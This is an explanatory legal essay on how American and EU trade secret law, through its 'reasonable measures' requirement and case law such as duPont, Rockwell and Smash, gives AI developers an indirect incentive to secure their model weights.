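# Trade secret and economic espionage law as an indirect mandate to secure model weights

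## What a trade secret is and why model weights depend on secrecy

A trade secret is information that is valuable because outsiders do not generally know it, and that its holder has made a reasonable effort to keep secret. Protection requires no application or registration and lasts as long as the information stays secret. Recipes, customer lists, manufacturing processes and source code can all be trade secrets. Model weights are the learned numbers that make a trained model work, and AI companies treat the weights of their unreleased models as trade secrets.

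American and European law both protect a trade secret only if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret, so a company that guards its information badly can lose the right to sue whoever takes it. Trade secret law does not order AI developers to secure their model weights, and no official checks whether they have, but a careless developer risks having no legal remedy if its weights are stolen. This creates an indirect mandate for security, whose strength depends a good deal on who the thief is.

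### What weights are, and why a copy cannot be recalled

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Lemley and Henderson, 2024) describes weights as large arrays of decimal numbers, often billions of them. Training starts from random values and changes them step by step until the model predicts better. The weights need separate inference software to carry out the calculations they encode, but anyone who has the weights can usually rewrite that software without much trouble.

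A thief therefore needs little more than the weights and suitable hardware. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice, and the copy performs just as well. The thief also avoids the cost of development. Closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on disguising weights in the memory of AI chips, warns that a competitor could serve a stolen model to customers at negligible marginal cost.

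People and machines have to use model weights, so a developer cannot lock them away entirely. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that many teams work on training a large model, so many people have access. Once the model is in service, copies run on rented chips and in shared data centres.

A developer also cannot recall a copy of its weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls the open release of weights irreversible, since users can modify, host and share the downloaded files without the developer seeing it. The same is true of a stolen file once the thief shares it. In 2023, unofficial copies of Meta's LLaMA model appeared online. Lemley and Henderson recount that Meta sent takedown requests to the sites hosting them, then gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the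 requests.

As of December 2025 there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Much of what lawyers say about weights is therefore inferred from the statutes and from cases about other kinds of information.

### The three statutes

The Economic Espionage Act (EEA) of 1996 made trade secret theft a federal crime. It also created a separate, more serious offence, economic espionage, for thieves who intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Under the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), that can include any company that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors. The EEA's definition of a trade secret drew on existing state law, as FindLaw's *Federal Protection of Trade Secrets* explains. Only the government can bring a case under the EEA's criminal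 provisions.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) of 2016 gave trade secret owners their own right to sue in federal court. Congress wrote it as an amendment to the EEA, so the same definition of a trade secret now applies in both civil suits and criminal prosecutions. IPWatchdog's *Definition of a ‘Trade Secret’ Under the DTSA* (2016) predicted that courts would look to the older criminal decisions for guidance. Owners can also sue under state law. Almost every state has adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, on which Congress modelled the DTSA, and the two are nearly identical in substance, according to Sprankling's *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era*.

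Directive (EU) 2016/943, the Trade Secrets Directive, governs trade secrets in the European Union. Member states had to write it into national law by June 2018. Before that, some countries protected business secrets through unfair competition law, others through contract, tort or criminal law, and a few had no dedicated rules. *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union*, a master's thesis (Dubey, 2026), describes the Directive as a common floor that sets one definition and a minimum set of civil remedies but lets states add stronger protection. The Directive does not harmonise criminal law, so whether stealing weights is also a crime, and under what conditions, varies by country.

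### The definition, element by element

The American definition of a trade secret is in 18 U.S.C. § 1839(3), and the European one is in Article 2(1) of the Directive.

| Element | United States, § 1839(3) | European Union, Article 2(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | All forms and types of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic or engineering information, however stored | Any information |
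| Secrecy | People who could profit from the information do not generally know it and cannot readily ascertain it by proper means | People in the circles that normally deal with such information do not generally know it and cannot readily get at it |
| Value | "Independent economic value, actual or potential," that comes from the secrecy | "Commercial value because it is secret" |
| Effort | The owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret | The person lawfully in control has taken "reasonable steps under the circumstances" to keep it secret |

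The American and EU definitions are alike because both meet the requirements of Article 39 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. Article 39 requires members to let people prevent others from acquiring, using or disclosing their information "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices", provided that the information is secret, valuable because it is secret, and subject to reasonable steps to keep it secret. The Directive repeats those three conditions almost word for word, while the American wording owes more to the Uniform Act.

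Weights easily meet the first element. The American list includes "programs, or codes", and neither text requires a human author, which matters because an automated process produces the weights. Sprankling argues that even information an AI system generates with little or no human help can be a trade secret, though he knew of no lawsuit that had tested the point.

Secrecy is hardly more difficult to establish while the model is unreleased. Under the Directive, information can be secret "in the precise configuration and assembly of its components", so weights can qualify even though each one is just a number such as 0.1. Dubey gives the example of a customer database compiled from public sources, where the combination is not public even though each entry is. The order and values of several billion weights fit that description very well. A rival could not readily work out the weights either.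 American courts mostly judge how readily information can be worked out by the time, effort and expense needed to reproduce it, and since training begins from random values, even a rival who repeated the whole process should expect different numbers.

The 2016 amendment also changed whose knowledge counts in deciding whether information is secret under the US statute, from "the public" to people who can obtain economic value from the information. For model weights, those people are mainly other AI developers.

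Sprankling cites a working definition of value from the Iowa Supreme Court, under which information has value if it would be useful to a competitor and would take cost, time and effort to duplicate. Frontier weights clearly meet this definition. Their value also comes from secrecy, as both texts require, because a developer that sells access to a model can charge much less once anyone else can run the same model.

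The remaining element, effort, is the only one that depends on how the developer behaves. If one company keeps its weights behind strict access controls and another keeps equally valuable weights on a server open to every employee and contractor, only the first might own a trade secret. American and European courts have decided case by case how much effort is enough.

This is probably why lawyers differ in how confident they sound. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context*, written by practitioners, says that frontier weights "comfortably satisfy" the American definition. *Developing and protecting AI systems*, guidance from the World Intellectual Property Organization, says only that weights "could be protected as confidential information". In Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), the trade secret scholar Camilla Hrdy begins her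 answer to whether weights can be trade secrets with "Potentially." Her answer is better because weights are a kind of information that can be a trade secret, but whether a particular developer's weights qualify depends on what that developer did to guard them.

### Why patents and copyright are poor substitutes

A developer with another good legal right in its weights could worry less about trade secret protection. Patents seem the obvious candidate. They are stronger in one important respect, because a patent holder can stop a competitor who reached the same invention independently, whereas trade secret law permits independent derivation and reverse engineering.

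A patent requires public disclosure. The application becomes public in as little as 18 months, according to Hrdy's post on Written Description, and protection typically ends 20 years after filing. Publishing the weights themselves would give the model away. Weights also may not be patentable at all. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners, reports that in the EU they are not patentable merely as abstract mathematical matter, although they may form part of a patentable solution to a technical problem. American applicants face a similar objection to "abstract ideas". A patent on a method that runs unseen on a rival's servers is also hard to enforce, because the owner may never discover the infringement.

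Copyright would suit the problem better, because it forbids copying, which is what a thief of weights does. But American copyright requires a human author with creative control over the work. Lemley and Henderson accept that developers choose the data and the training method, though nobody chooses the individual numbers. The US Copyright Office has compared a user's prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist, and Lemley and Henderson think the comparison fits the training of a model at least as well. They also object that American copyright excludes systems and methods of operation, and that weights are entirely functional.

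Lemley and Henderson distinguish weights from object code, the ones and zeros of a compiled program, which courts protect even though no human writes it digit by digit either. They argue that object code is a translation of source code that a programmer wrote, while weights have no such original. That seems right, though no ruling they cite settles the point. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, leaving in place a decision against copyright in a picture that a machine had made by itself (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The case is a bad sign for developers, but model training involves far more human decision than that picture did, so it doesn't directly answer whether copyright covers weights.

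European scholars also doubt that copyright protects model weights. Sousa e Silva (2024), in *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, sees three obstacles: weights are not code in a programming language, no programmer controls their final values, and they are purely functional. He thinks there are arguments against the first two. The third is harder to answer, because a weight can only be expressed as the number it is, and the EU's Court of Justice has held that there is no originality where technical function dictates the expression. Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi (2024), in *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression*, leave open the possibility that choosing the data, algorithms and parameters is enough to make the trainers authors.

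Developers have another reason to be careful with copyright arguments. A developer could claim copyright against a thief by describing its weights as a compressed form of the works used in training, but this would help its own opponents, since those works mostly belong to other people, many of whom are suing. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that if a model contains a copy of a protected work in the legal sense, creating the model can itself be infringement, and so can downloading its weights.

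EU law offers one more possible protection for weights, a special right for the makers of databases. Sousa e Silva argues that a file of weights can count as a database, since the Court of Justice now reads that word broadly. His argument is weakest on the right's investment requirement. Spending on collecting existing material counts, but the court has excluded spending on creating it, and training looks a lot like creation. He suggests that weights represent information already present in the training data, so that training gathers and arranges it, but he concedes that the requirement is hard to satisfy. Even if he is correct, only companies and individuals based in the EU can hold the right, which excludes the big American developers.

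Contracts fill some of the gap. A developer can and should bind its employees, suppliers and customers to secrecy, but those contracts don't bind an outside hacker. So Chambers concludes that in practice weights may depend mainly on trade secrets and contract, and against an outsider that mostly means trade secrets.

### How weak security becomes a lost remedy

Suppose a developer guards its weights poorly and someone copies them. The developer sues, and the defendant replies that the developer never took reasonable measures to keep the weights secret. If the court agrees, the weights are not a trade secret. Misappropriation means wrongfully acquiring, using or disclosing a trade secret, so the claim under the DTSA or the Directive fails, however dishonest the defendant was. Dubey calls the European requirement of reasonable measures "a positive duty of self-help".

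American prosecutors must also prove that the victim took reasonable measures to protect its secret. The U.S. Department of Justice's *18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Three*, a page from its archived manual for prosecutors, lists the existence of a trade secret as an element of economic espionage, and reasonable measures are part of the definition of a trade secret. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Trade Secret—Defined*, includes them among three things that jurors must find. Prosecutors must meet the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt, so a defence lawyer has every reason to challenge the victim's security, as lawyers for the former Google engineer Linwei Ding had the chance to do.

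If model weights don't qualify as a trade secret, the developer may still have a contract claim against an employee who broke a promise of secrecy, and breaking into a computer is a crime whether or not it holds a trade secret. But the developer loses the claim that covers the taking and use of the weights themselves, including use by someone who never signed anything but knew where the weights came from.

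An ordinary security regulation sets a standard in advance, inspectors check compliance, and a company that falls short can be fined even if nothing has gone wrong. Under trade secret law, courts look at a developer's security only after a theft, and only if somebody brings a case. A developer whose weights are never stolen faces no penalty under this law for leaving them exposed, and one that would never sue has little reason to worry that weak security would lose it the case.

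The United States came a little closer to a direct rule in October 2023, when an executive order on AI required companies to report the physical and cybersecurity measures protecting their model weights (Law360, *The Pros And Cons Of Protecting AI As Trade Secrets*, 2024). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

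## How American courts decide whether measures were reasonable

The DTSA requires an owner to have taken "reasonable measures" but does not define them. When Congress passed the EEA in 1996, it stated that what counts as reasonable "may vary significantly" from one industry to another, as *A Statistical Analysis of Trade Secret Litigation in Federal Courts* (Almeling, Snyder et al., 2010) notes. Judges have since worked out the meaning, mostly in disputes over things like machine parts and customer lists, so a lawyer advising an AI developer has to reason from those cases.

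### Who has to prove it, and who decides

In a civil suit, the owner must prove it more likely than not that its measures were reasonable. This is a lower standard than prosecutors must meet in a criminal trial.

The defendant can challenge the adequacy of the owner's security at several stages of the case. On a motion to dismiss, the judge looks only at the complaint, assumes the facts in it are true, and asks whether they make a plausible claim. On a motion for summary judgment, which usually comes after the two sides exchange evidence, the judge asks whether a reasonable jury could find for the owner. If one could, the case goes to trial. An owner who wants quick relief may also ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains the defendant while the case is pending, and the judge then has to estimate who will probably win.

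Whether measures were reasonable is a question of fact, so in principle the jury decides it, though jurors may find this hard. *“Reasonable [Cybersecurity] Measures” for Digital Trade Secrets* (Sachdev, 2025) cites a guide for federal judges which warns that jurors will seldom know what security risks a particular business faces or what it could have done to reduce them. Sachdev adds that judges have little material to draw on when instructing jurors. In practice both sides hire expert witnesses, and the jury chooses between them.

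### The aerial photographs

In March 1969 two photographers, Rolfe and Gary Christopher, flew over a plant that the chemical company DuPont was building in Beaumont, Texas. They took sixteen pictures for a client they refused to name. The plant had no roof yet, so a skilled person could have used the photographs to work out the unpatented process DuPont had developed for making methanol. When DuPont sued, the Christophers argued that they had flown in public airspace, broken no aviation rule and breached no one's confidence.

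In *E.I. duPont de Nemours v. Christopher* (1970), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for DuPont and held that aerial photography was an improper way to get the company's secret, whether or not the flight was legal. A competitor may learn a process by taking the finished product apart or doing its own research, but it may not take the process from an owner who is using reasonable precautions at the time. The court decided only that DuPont had a valid claim and sent the case back for trial.

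The Christophers' best argument was that DuPont had left its secret visible from the air. The court answered that putting a roof over the unfinished plant would have been enormously expensive and would have prevented "nothing more than a school boy's trick". It would require ordinary fences and roofs, but "an impenetrable fortress is an unreasonable requirement". An owner also did not have to guard against "the unanticipated, the undetectable, or the unpreventable methods of espionage".

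This is the most favourable passage in American trade secret law for a company with imperfect security, but it's easy to read too much into it. The court relied on the cost of the roof and on how hard the spying was to foresee, and both can change. An overflight would be much less surprising now than in 1969, because anybody can buy a drone with a camera. An AI developer could cite the case to explain why it had no defence against a new method of attack. That argument would be much weaker for stolen passwords or departing employees with memory sticks, because every security team expects them and the precautions against them are cheap.

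### Posner's weighing of cost against benefit

The other leading case came 21 years later and concerned spare parts for newspaper printing presses. Rockwell Graphic Systems made the presses and often paid independent machine shops to make the parts. To make a part, a shop needed a "piece part drawing", which gave the part's dimensions, alloys and method of manufacture. Two Rockwell employees, Fleck and Peloso, later joined a competitor, DEV Industries. Rockwell had fired Peloso after a security guard caught him carrying drawings out of the plant. When Rockwell sued, it found that DEV had 100 of its drawings.

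Rockwell kept the drawings in a vault, in a building that only authorised employees with identification could enter. Its 200 engineers signed confidentiality agreements and had to sign drawings out. But both the engineers and the machine shops could make copies. Rockwell's agreements required the shops to return drawings after each job, but Rockwell never enforced this, and it even let unsuccessful bidders keep theirs. Tens of thousands of copies were circulating outside the vault, many of them outside the company. A magistrate and then a district judge concluded that Rockwell no longer had a trade secret, and gave DEV summary judgment.

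The Seventh Circuit reversed that decision in *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991). Judge Richard Posner wrote that Rockwell could have done more, but he asked whether the extra security would have been worth more than it cost, counting lost productivity as a cost. If Rockwell had banned copying, a team of engineers would have had to share a single drawing, and the machine shops could not have worked at all. "Perfect security is not optimum security," he concluded. Since the answer depends on facts that people in the trade know best, a judge should take the question away from the jury "only in an extreme case".

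Suppose, to use invented figures, that a precaution costs a developer $2 million a year, including the time it wastes, and lowers the yearly chance of theft from 3 per cent to 2. If a theft would cost the developer $500 million, the precaution saves $5 million a year on average, and a jury that followed Posner would expect the developer to have taken it. If a theft would cost $50 million, the precaution saves only $500,000, and the developer can reasonably do without it. Nobody has such exact numbers, and Posner admitted that the question can be stated more precisely than it can be answered. But under the same reasoning that excused Rockwell's loose control of its copies, a frontier AI company whose secret cost hundreds of millions of dollars to make would be expected to do more to protect it.

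Posner also explained why the victim's precautions should matter legally. First, they are evidence of theft. Rockwell could not prove directly how DEV had got the drawings, but the more tightly Rockwell had guarded them, the less likely it was that DEV had got them honestly. Second, precautions are evidence of value, since a company that spends almost nothing on guarding its information probably doesn't think it is worth much. Third, if an owner has let its secret become so exposed that the defendant could have obtained it lawfully, damages would be a windfall for the owner.

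Those reasons apply unevenly to model weights. A rival that holds a file identical to the developer's weights can't plausibly claim to have trained them itself, because independent training should produce different numbers. The developer therefore has less need of its precautions to prove copying, but it may still need them to show who copied the file and when, and to rebut a defendant who says the file was already circulating online. The argument about value is also weak here, because nobody will doubt that frontier weights are valuable.

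### What makes the standard rise or fall

Both rulings predate the DTSA. DuPont's case arose under Texas law and Rockwell's under Illinois law. But the DTSA's requirement is much the same, and later judges have continued to hold that what counts as reasonable depends on the circumstances.

Sachdev suggests that a court should consider the secret's value, where and how the owner stores it, and who might want it before looking at particular security measures. A frontier developer should expect a demanding standard on all three counts, because its weights are extremely valuable, sit on networked machines, and might be wanted by rival companies and foreign governments. The owner's size also matters, so a start-up with a good model and nine employees could meet the standard with less security than Google. An Illinois federal court remarked in 2018 that reasonable steps for "a two or three person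 shop" may differ from those for a larger company, according to Law360's *‘Reasonable Measures’ For Protecting Trade Secrets* (2019), an article by lawyers at Winston & Strawn.

AI may raise the standard for reasonable measures. Gershenson and Pope (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, describe a possible arms race in which AI makes more information easy to work out and owners must keep improving their defences, perhaps until they spend too much on them. They don't point to a court that has raised the standard for this reason.

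Judges have disagreed about whether an owner must protect its best secrets better than its other information. In *Rockwell*, DEV complained that the company had stamped the same confidentiality notice on drawings that were not secret. Posner rejected the argument because it would leave owners "on the razor's edge", at risk whether they stamped too much or too little. Yet in 2018 another Illinois federal court dismissed a claim by a fund administrator, Opus, because the company had done nothing to distinguish its supposed secrets from the rest of its corporate information. The two decisions aren't strictly inconsistent, since Posner declined to penalize excess caution, while the later court saw no special caution. The safer course for a model developer is to protect its weights more strictly than its routine information, because giving both the same protection risks a ruling like the one against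 Opus.

### Two owners who lost

Turret Labs wrote Dock EnRoll, a program for scheduling and paying for air cargo shipments. It gave Lufthansa Cargo Americas an exclusive licence and let Lufthansa decide who could log in. According to Turret's complaint, a competitor, CargoSprint, posed as a freight forwarder, got access through Lufthansa, saw far more of the system than a forwarder should, and built an identical program.

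In *Turret Labs v. CargoSprint* (2022), the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of a trade secret claim because Turret had not alleged that Lufthansa, or any other user of its software, had to keep what they saw confidential. Turret said it kept its servers in monitored cages in a data centre with restricted entry, and let only people with approved usernames and passwords use the software. But the alleged secret was mostly what the software did, which every user could see. Physical security was "largely irrelevant" if Lufthansa could give access to someone who wanted to copy the software. Turret also hinted in its complaint that CargoSprint had hacked further into the system, but it did not explain how any of its measures might have prevented that.

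The *Turret Labs* order is not binding precedent, and its facts differ from those of a typical AI company. Customers who use a model through a website never see its weights. A closer comparison is *InteliClear*, a 2020 Ninth Circuit decision that the Second Circuit cited with approval. The owner in that case had encrypted and compiled its source code and made licensees promise confidentiality, and the Ninth Circuit held that this was reasonable. *Turret Labs* is more relevant when a developer places its weights with a cloud company or a licensee. The developer then needs a contract that obliges the partner to keep the weights secret and to control who else gets access, and strong security on its own premises won't make up for the lack of one.

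In the Delaware case, Smash Franchise Partners sold franchises in a business that crushes the rubbish in customers' skips so that each skip holds more. Todd Perri pretended to want a franchise, joined a series of video calls about the business, and set up a competitor called Dumpster Devil with a college friend. He cancelled a visit at which he would have learned the company's real secrets, saying his dog was sick.

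In *Smash Franchise Partners, LLC v. Kanda Holdings, Inc.* (2020), the Delaware Court of Chancery denied Smash a preliminary injunction to shut down Perri's competing business, though the judge called Perri's conduct "disingenuous and underhanded." Smash had used the same Zoom meeting code for every call, without a password or the waiting room that lets a host check people before admitting them. A sales agent was supposed to take a roll call and remove strangers, but she didn't, and twenty people whom nobody could identify listened in.

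The ruling on security was a fallback, because the judge had already found that most of the information was public or too general to be a trade secret. He didn't do Posner's calculation either, but it would have given the same result, since a password on a video call costs nothing. DuPont's secret was just as exposed, but the only way to protect it would have been to build a very expensive roof.

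Smash also hurt its case by ignoring its own procedure. The Winston & Strawn lawyers describe a similar loss in Illinois. A company called Call One had a policy of labelling all its confidential information but had not labelled the information that the defendant took, and the judge granted summary judgment against it. If a developer writes a security policy for its weights and then lets engineers work around it, that policy may become the other side's best evidence.

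### Software and AI cases of 2025 and 2026

Courts are getting more chances to develop the test. Trade secret claims in federal district courts reached new highs in 2025, according to Rivera and Masarek's *Beyond the Headline Trends* (2026).

The Tenth Circuit's *Snyder v. Beam Technologies, Inc* (2025) concerned a digital file that the claimant had not created. John Snyder had downloaded a list of more than 40,000 names from a former employer's customer database, according to IP Update's *From confidential to careless* (2025). He later worked for Beam Technologies and shared a list of insurance brokers with colleagues there. After he left, he sued Beam for taking it. The court upheld summary judgment against him. The majority, as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Tenth Circuit Partially Reverses Denial of Employee’s Trade Secret Claim* (2025), said he had shared the list openly with several Beam employees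 "without any restrictions or notice that the information was a trade secret". The law firm Proskauer adds that storing the list somewhere private was not enough. The same lesson applies to files in the cloud, because a password keeps strangers out but does not notify the people who have it of any limits on using the contents.

The Fourth Circuit revived a suit over insurance pricing software that the owner's former insiders had allegedly taken to a new competitor. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025*, the court held that confidentiality agreements in employment contracts may be enough on their own, at least when a court is considering only the complaint. The Illinois court was stricter with Opus in 2018, when it said that such an agreement "without more" was not enough. Where a developer sues may therefore matter at the start of a case, but by summary judgment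 it would be rash to rely on confidentiality agreements alone in any court.

In *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, a woman without a lawyer claimed that OpenAI had misappropriated frameworks for AI development that she had created while using ChatGPT. A federal court in northern California dismissed her claim in 2026 because she had voluntarily disclosed the material to OpenAI and could not show that she had kept it secret, as the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) explains. IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) calls the ruling the first to directly address trade secrets and chatbots.

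Sharing a secret with an outside AI service does not necessarily destroy it. Rockwell gave its drawings to dozens of machine shops without losing protection, because a secret can be disclosed to a limited group for a particular purpose under a duty of confidence. A company whose contract with an AI provider imposes such a duty should be in Rockwell's position, not Trinidad's. This matters to AI developers too, because their engineers may use other companies' coding tools on the systems that hold their weights.

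Courts decided several other recent software cases on grounds other than security, mainly the owner's failure to identify its secrets specifically. In January 2026 the Federal Circuit ruled against Applied Predictive Technologies, a business analytics company that accused a competitor, MarketDial, of taking 14 trade secrets. WilmerHale's *Readily Ascertainable* (2026) reports that the company had failed to define its secrets clearly and to substantiate them. The Seventh Circuit rejected another software claim because the owner described what its program did without identifying "specific and concrete" secrets, according to Mondaq's *Seventh Circuit Affirms Summary Judgment in Software Trade Secrets Case*. Elon Musk's company xAI had the same problem when it challenged a California law on disclosing training data. The court denied it a preliminary injunction and criticized its "generalized,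 abstract pleading" about its datasets, according to a summary from EACCNY, a business chamber.

Weights are easier to identify precisely than most software secrets, because a developer can point to a single file whose exact contents are the secret. A general approach to training would be much harder to define. For a defendant in a case about stolen weights, challenging the developer's security is therefore more promising than disputing what the secret is.

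### How often owners fail, and what helps them

Almeling and colleagues, five lawyers at the firm O'Melveny & Myers, read 394 written opinions that federal district courts issued between 1950 and 2008. In 63.2 per cent of them, the court never expressly decided whether the owner's measures were reasonable. Courts found the measures reasonable in 22.3 per cent and inadequate in 13.1 per cent, and the few remaining results were mixed. Among the 140 cases with a clear answer, then, courts found the measures reasonable about 63 per cent of the time. Owners did better in the more recent cases, where courts found the measures reasonable in 26 per cent and inadequate in only 6 per cent, compared with 22 and 14 per cent in the older cases.

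These figures somewhat overstate the owners' success. The lawyers counted an owner as having passed if it survived the stage that the case had reached, for example because a judge thought the question should go to a jury. They also left out settlements and jury verdicts. The element becomes a greater risk to owners as a case goes on. Courts found the owner's measures inadequate in 12 per cent of the decisions in which a defendant defeated a preliminary injunction or similar early order, and in 30 per cent of those in which a defendant won summary judgment. By summary judgment, the defendant has had time to see how the owner actually handled its secret. The 30 per cent figure suggests that Posner's extreme case is fairly common.

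The lawyers then tested which precautions were associated with a court finding the measures reasonable. A court was almost 25 times as likely to do so if the owner had confidentiality agreements with its employees, almost 43 times as likely if it had them with business partners, and more than 18 times as likely if it limited access to certain people. These multiples are unreliable because owners that use one precaution tend to use others, which makes the effects hard to separate. The lawyers warned that this overlap may have inflated the numbers. The ranking of the precautions is more believable than the sizes of the multiples, although the summary at the front of the article names only the two kinds of agreement as significant.

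Judges said surprisingly little about technical security in their opinions. They mentioned computer protections such as passwords in 4 per cent of the cases up to 2007 and in 13 per cent of those from 2008. They mentioned record keeping, which included logs of who had looked at the secret, once in the entire sample.

A companion study by the same team reviewed 2,077 state appellate decisions from 1995 to 2009 and analysed 358 of them, according to *New Article on Trade Secret Litigation in State Courts Released* (2011). Littler's *How Are Trade Secrets Being Protected in State Court?* reports that owners won only 41 per cent of these appeals. Agreements with employees again mattered most, followed by physical protections, computer safeguards and agreements with third parties.

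The Winston & Strawn lawyers looked at more recent cases and found that courts made a specific finding of inadequate measures in 11 per cent of contested cases from 2009 to 2018. That is close to the earlier 13.1 per cent, although the two studies drew their samples differently. The lawyers think their figure understates the problem, since some victims with poor security will have decided not to sue. This point is sound, although their article is partly an advertisement for good legal advice.

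The defendant was an employee or business partner in more than 85 per cent of the federal cases and 93 per cent of the state ones. That surely helps to explain why agreements do so well, since they bind those people. With so few outsiders among the defendants, the statistics are of very little use for predicting how a court would judge a developer's defences against an outside hacker.

### Two labs with the same weights

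Two hypothetical AI companies, Alder and Birch, own identical weights. Alder's employees, contractors and cloud provider have all signed confidentiality agreements. Only the forty engineers who need the weights for their work can open them, and the system logs every download. Birch keeps its weights in a shared cloud folder that anyone with the link can open, and the link is in a chat channel that all 600 employees and contractors can read. Birch has no confidentiality agreements, doesn't mark the file as secret, and keeps no record of who downloads it. An engineer at each company copies the weights to a personal drive and takes them to a competitor.

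Alder should easily get past a motion to dismiss. It has the agreements that seem to have been enough in the Fourth Circuit, and it also limits access. At summary judgment, the competitor's expert will list everything else Alder might have done, such as blocking large transfers, requiring a second engineer to approve each download, or keeping the weights on machines that cannot send files out. Some of these measures might have been worth the cost, given the value of the weights. But Rockwell also could have done more, and it had tens of thousands of loose copies. A judge would probably send the question to a jury, which would probably side with Alder. The logs would help most with a different part of the case, proving that this engineer took the file on a particular night.

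Alder could lose if its "need to know" list included 400 people because managers approved every request, or if its logs showed strange downloads for months and nobody looked. The competitor could then argue that Alder mostly didn't put its security policies into practice. *Smash* and *Call One* suggest that judges take that argument seriously.

Birch has a very weak claim because it gave its most valuable file to 600 people without restriction or notice, which is close to what Snyder did with his list. The cloud provider's guards and locked server rooms won't help, for the same reason Turret's cages didn't. The missing precautions would also have cost almost nothing. Birch could have limited the bucket to named users in an afternoon, with little disruption to its engineers. If the complaint described the bucket accurately, a court might well dismiss the claim. If the claim survived, the court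 would more likely than not grant summary judgment against Birch later.

Birch's lawyers would argue that its engineers owed a duty of confidence even without a signed agreement. Courts sometimes infer such a duty from the relationship, as Almeling and colleagues point out, and every engineer at an AI company knows not to share the weights. If Birch's employment contracts had contained an ordinary confidentiality clause, the case would be much closer. It would probably survive a motion to dismiss in the Fourth Circuit and might reach a jury.

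Now suppose that the thief is an outside hacker. Alder's agreements don't bind him, so its case depends more on its access controls. If he used a technique that nobody had seen before, *duPont* directly supports Alder. If he guessed an administrator's password, and Alder had never turned on a second login check, the outcome is harder to predict. The hacker may have needed no skill to steal from Birch, because he could have clicked on the link after someone forwarded it.

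## How the European test of reasonable steps works

If Alder and Birch kept their weights in Frankfurt, a court there would also ask whether each company had done enough to guard them. Article 2(1)(c) of the Trade Secrets Directive requires "reasonable steps under the circumstances" but doesn't list any steps, set a minimum level of security or refer to a technical standard. National courts have had to decide which steps are reasonable, and they haven't all agreed.

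### What member states can add

Member states may exceed the Directive's minimum, but they may not make protection harder to get. Dubey thinks Germany may have broken this rule, because its 2019 Trade Secrets Act adds a condition that isn't in the Directive: the owner must have a legitimate interest in keeping the information secret. A frontier developer would easily meet this condition.

A state could arguably protect even an owner who took no steps at all. In practice, the extra protection comes mostly from neighbouring areas of law. *Trade Secrets Litigation Trends in the EU* (2023), a study for the EU's Intellectual Property Office, found that 35 per cent of trade secret proceedings also included a claim of unfair competition, and that those claims succeeded 36 per cent of the time. A developer with poor security might therefore still have a case against a dishonest rival, though not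 a strong one.

### What a court can order

While a case is pending, a European court can order the defendant to stop using or disclosing the secret. If the owner wins, the court can make that order permanent, award damages, and require the defendant to destroy files that contain the secret and recall products that benefit significantly from it. The court must also consider whether each order is proportionate. A ban on using stolen weights would shut down a chatbot that runs on them, even though the chatbot may not count as a "good" that can be recalled. The owner can also sue a company that received the secret from someone else, if that company knew or should have known that the source had no right to pass it on.

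Damages have mostly been small. EUIPO counted 107 proceedings in which courts awarded damages, and could find the amount in 60 of them. The median award was €32,711 and the largest was about €7.9 million, far less than the cost of developing a frontier model. Most of the disputes in the study concerned commercial information such as customer lists and prices, so these figures are a poor guide to what a court would award for frontier weights.

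Criminal penalties remain a national matter. Criminal cases made up 6 per cent of the EUIPO's sample and were very unevenly spread across countries. Spain had 12 among its 50 proceedings, while Belgium had none among 59.

### The German appeal courts

Germany is the best place to study how the test has developed, because the Directive changed German law so much. German courts used to ask whether the owner intended to keep the information secret and had an interest in doing so. Since April 2019, the owner has had to prove that it took reasonable steps to keep the information secret.

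In November 2020 the Stuttgart Court of Appeal held that a company must lock up paper documents containing trade secrets, or lock the room where it keeps them, according to Mondaq's *Keeping Trade Secrets Secret*. This requirement is modest but unusually specific for a test that courts call flexible. The obvious digital equivalent is a folder that only named people can open, while Birch's shared link is more like an unlocked room.

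The Hamm Court of Appeal had ruled two months earlier in a dispute over tamping units, machines that pack stones under railway track. The claimant lost and appealed to the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), which announced in December 2021 that it intended to dismiss the appeal and did so in May 2022. The claimant had also relied on unfair competition law, and BGH's *Darlegungs- und Beweislast im wettbewerbsrechtlichen Unterlassungsprozess* (2021) deals with who must prove that an imitator got around the owner's secrecy measures. This question should matter less to an AI developer than to a machine maker, because a rival can hardly arrive at identical weights honestly, as it might with a similar machine.

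The Düsseldorf Court of Appeal gave the fullest statement of the test in March 2021, in a case about technical drawings. It held that the drawings were trade secrets even though a competitor could have worked out parts of them by examining the product. The owner did not need "optimal protection" or "extreme security". The court listed nine factors for judges to consider:

- the type of secret
- how the company uses it
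- its value and what it cost to develop
- the nature of the information
- its importance to the company
- the company's size
- the company's usual secrecy measures
- how it labels the information
- what it has agreed with employees and business partners

As under the American test, these factors point to a demanding standard for frontier weights.

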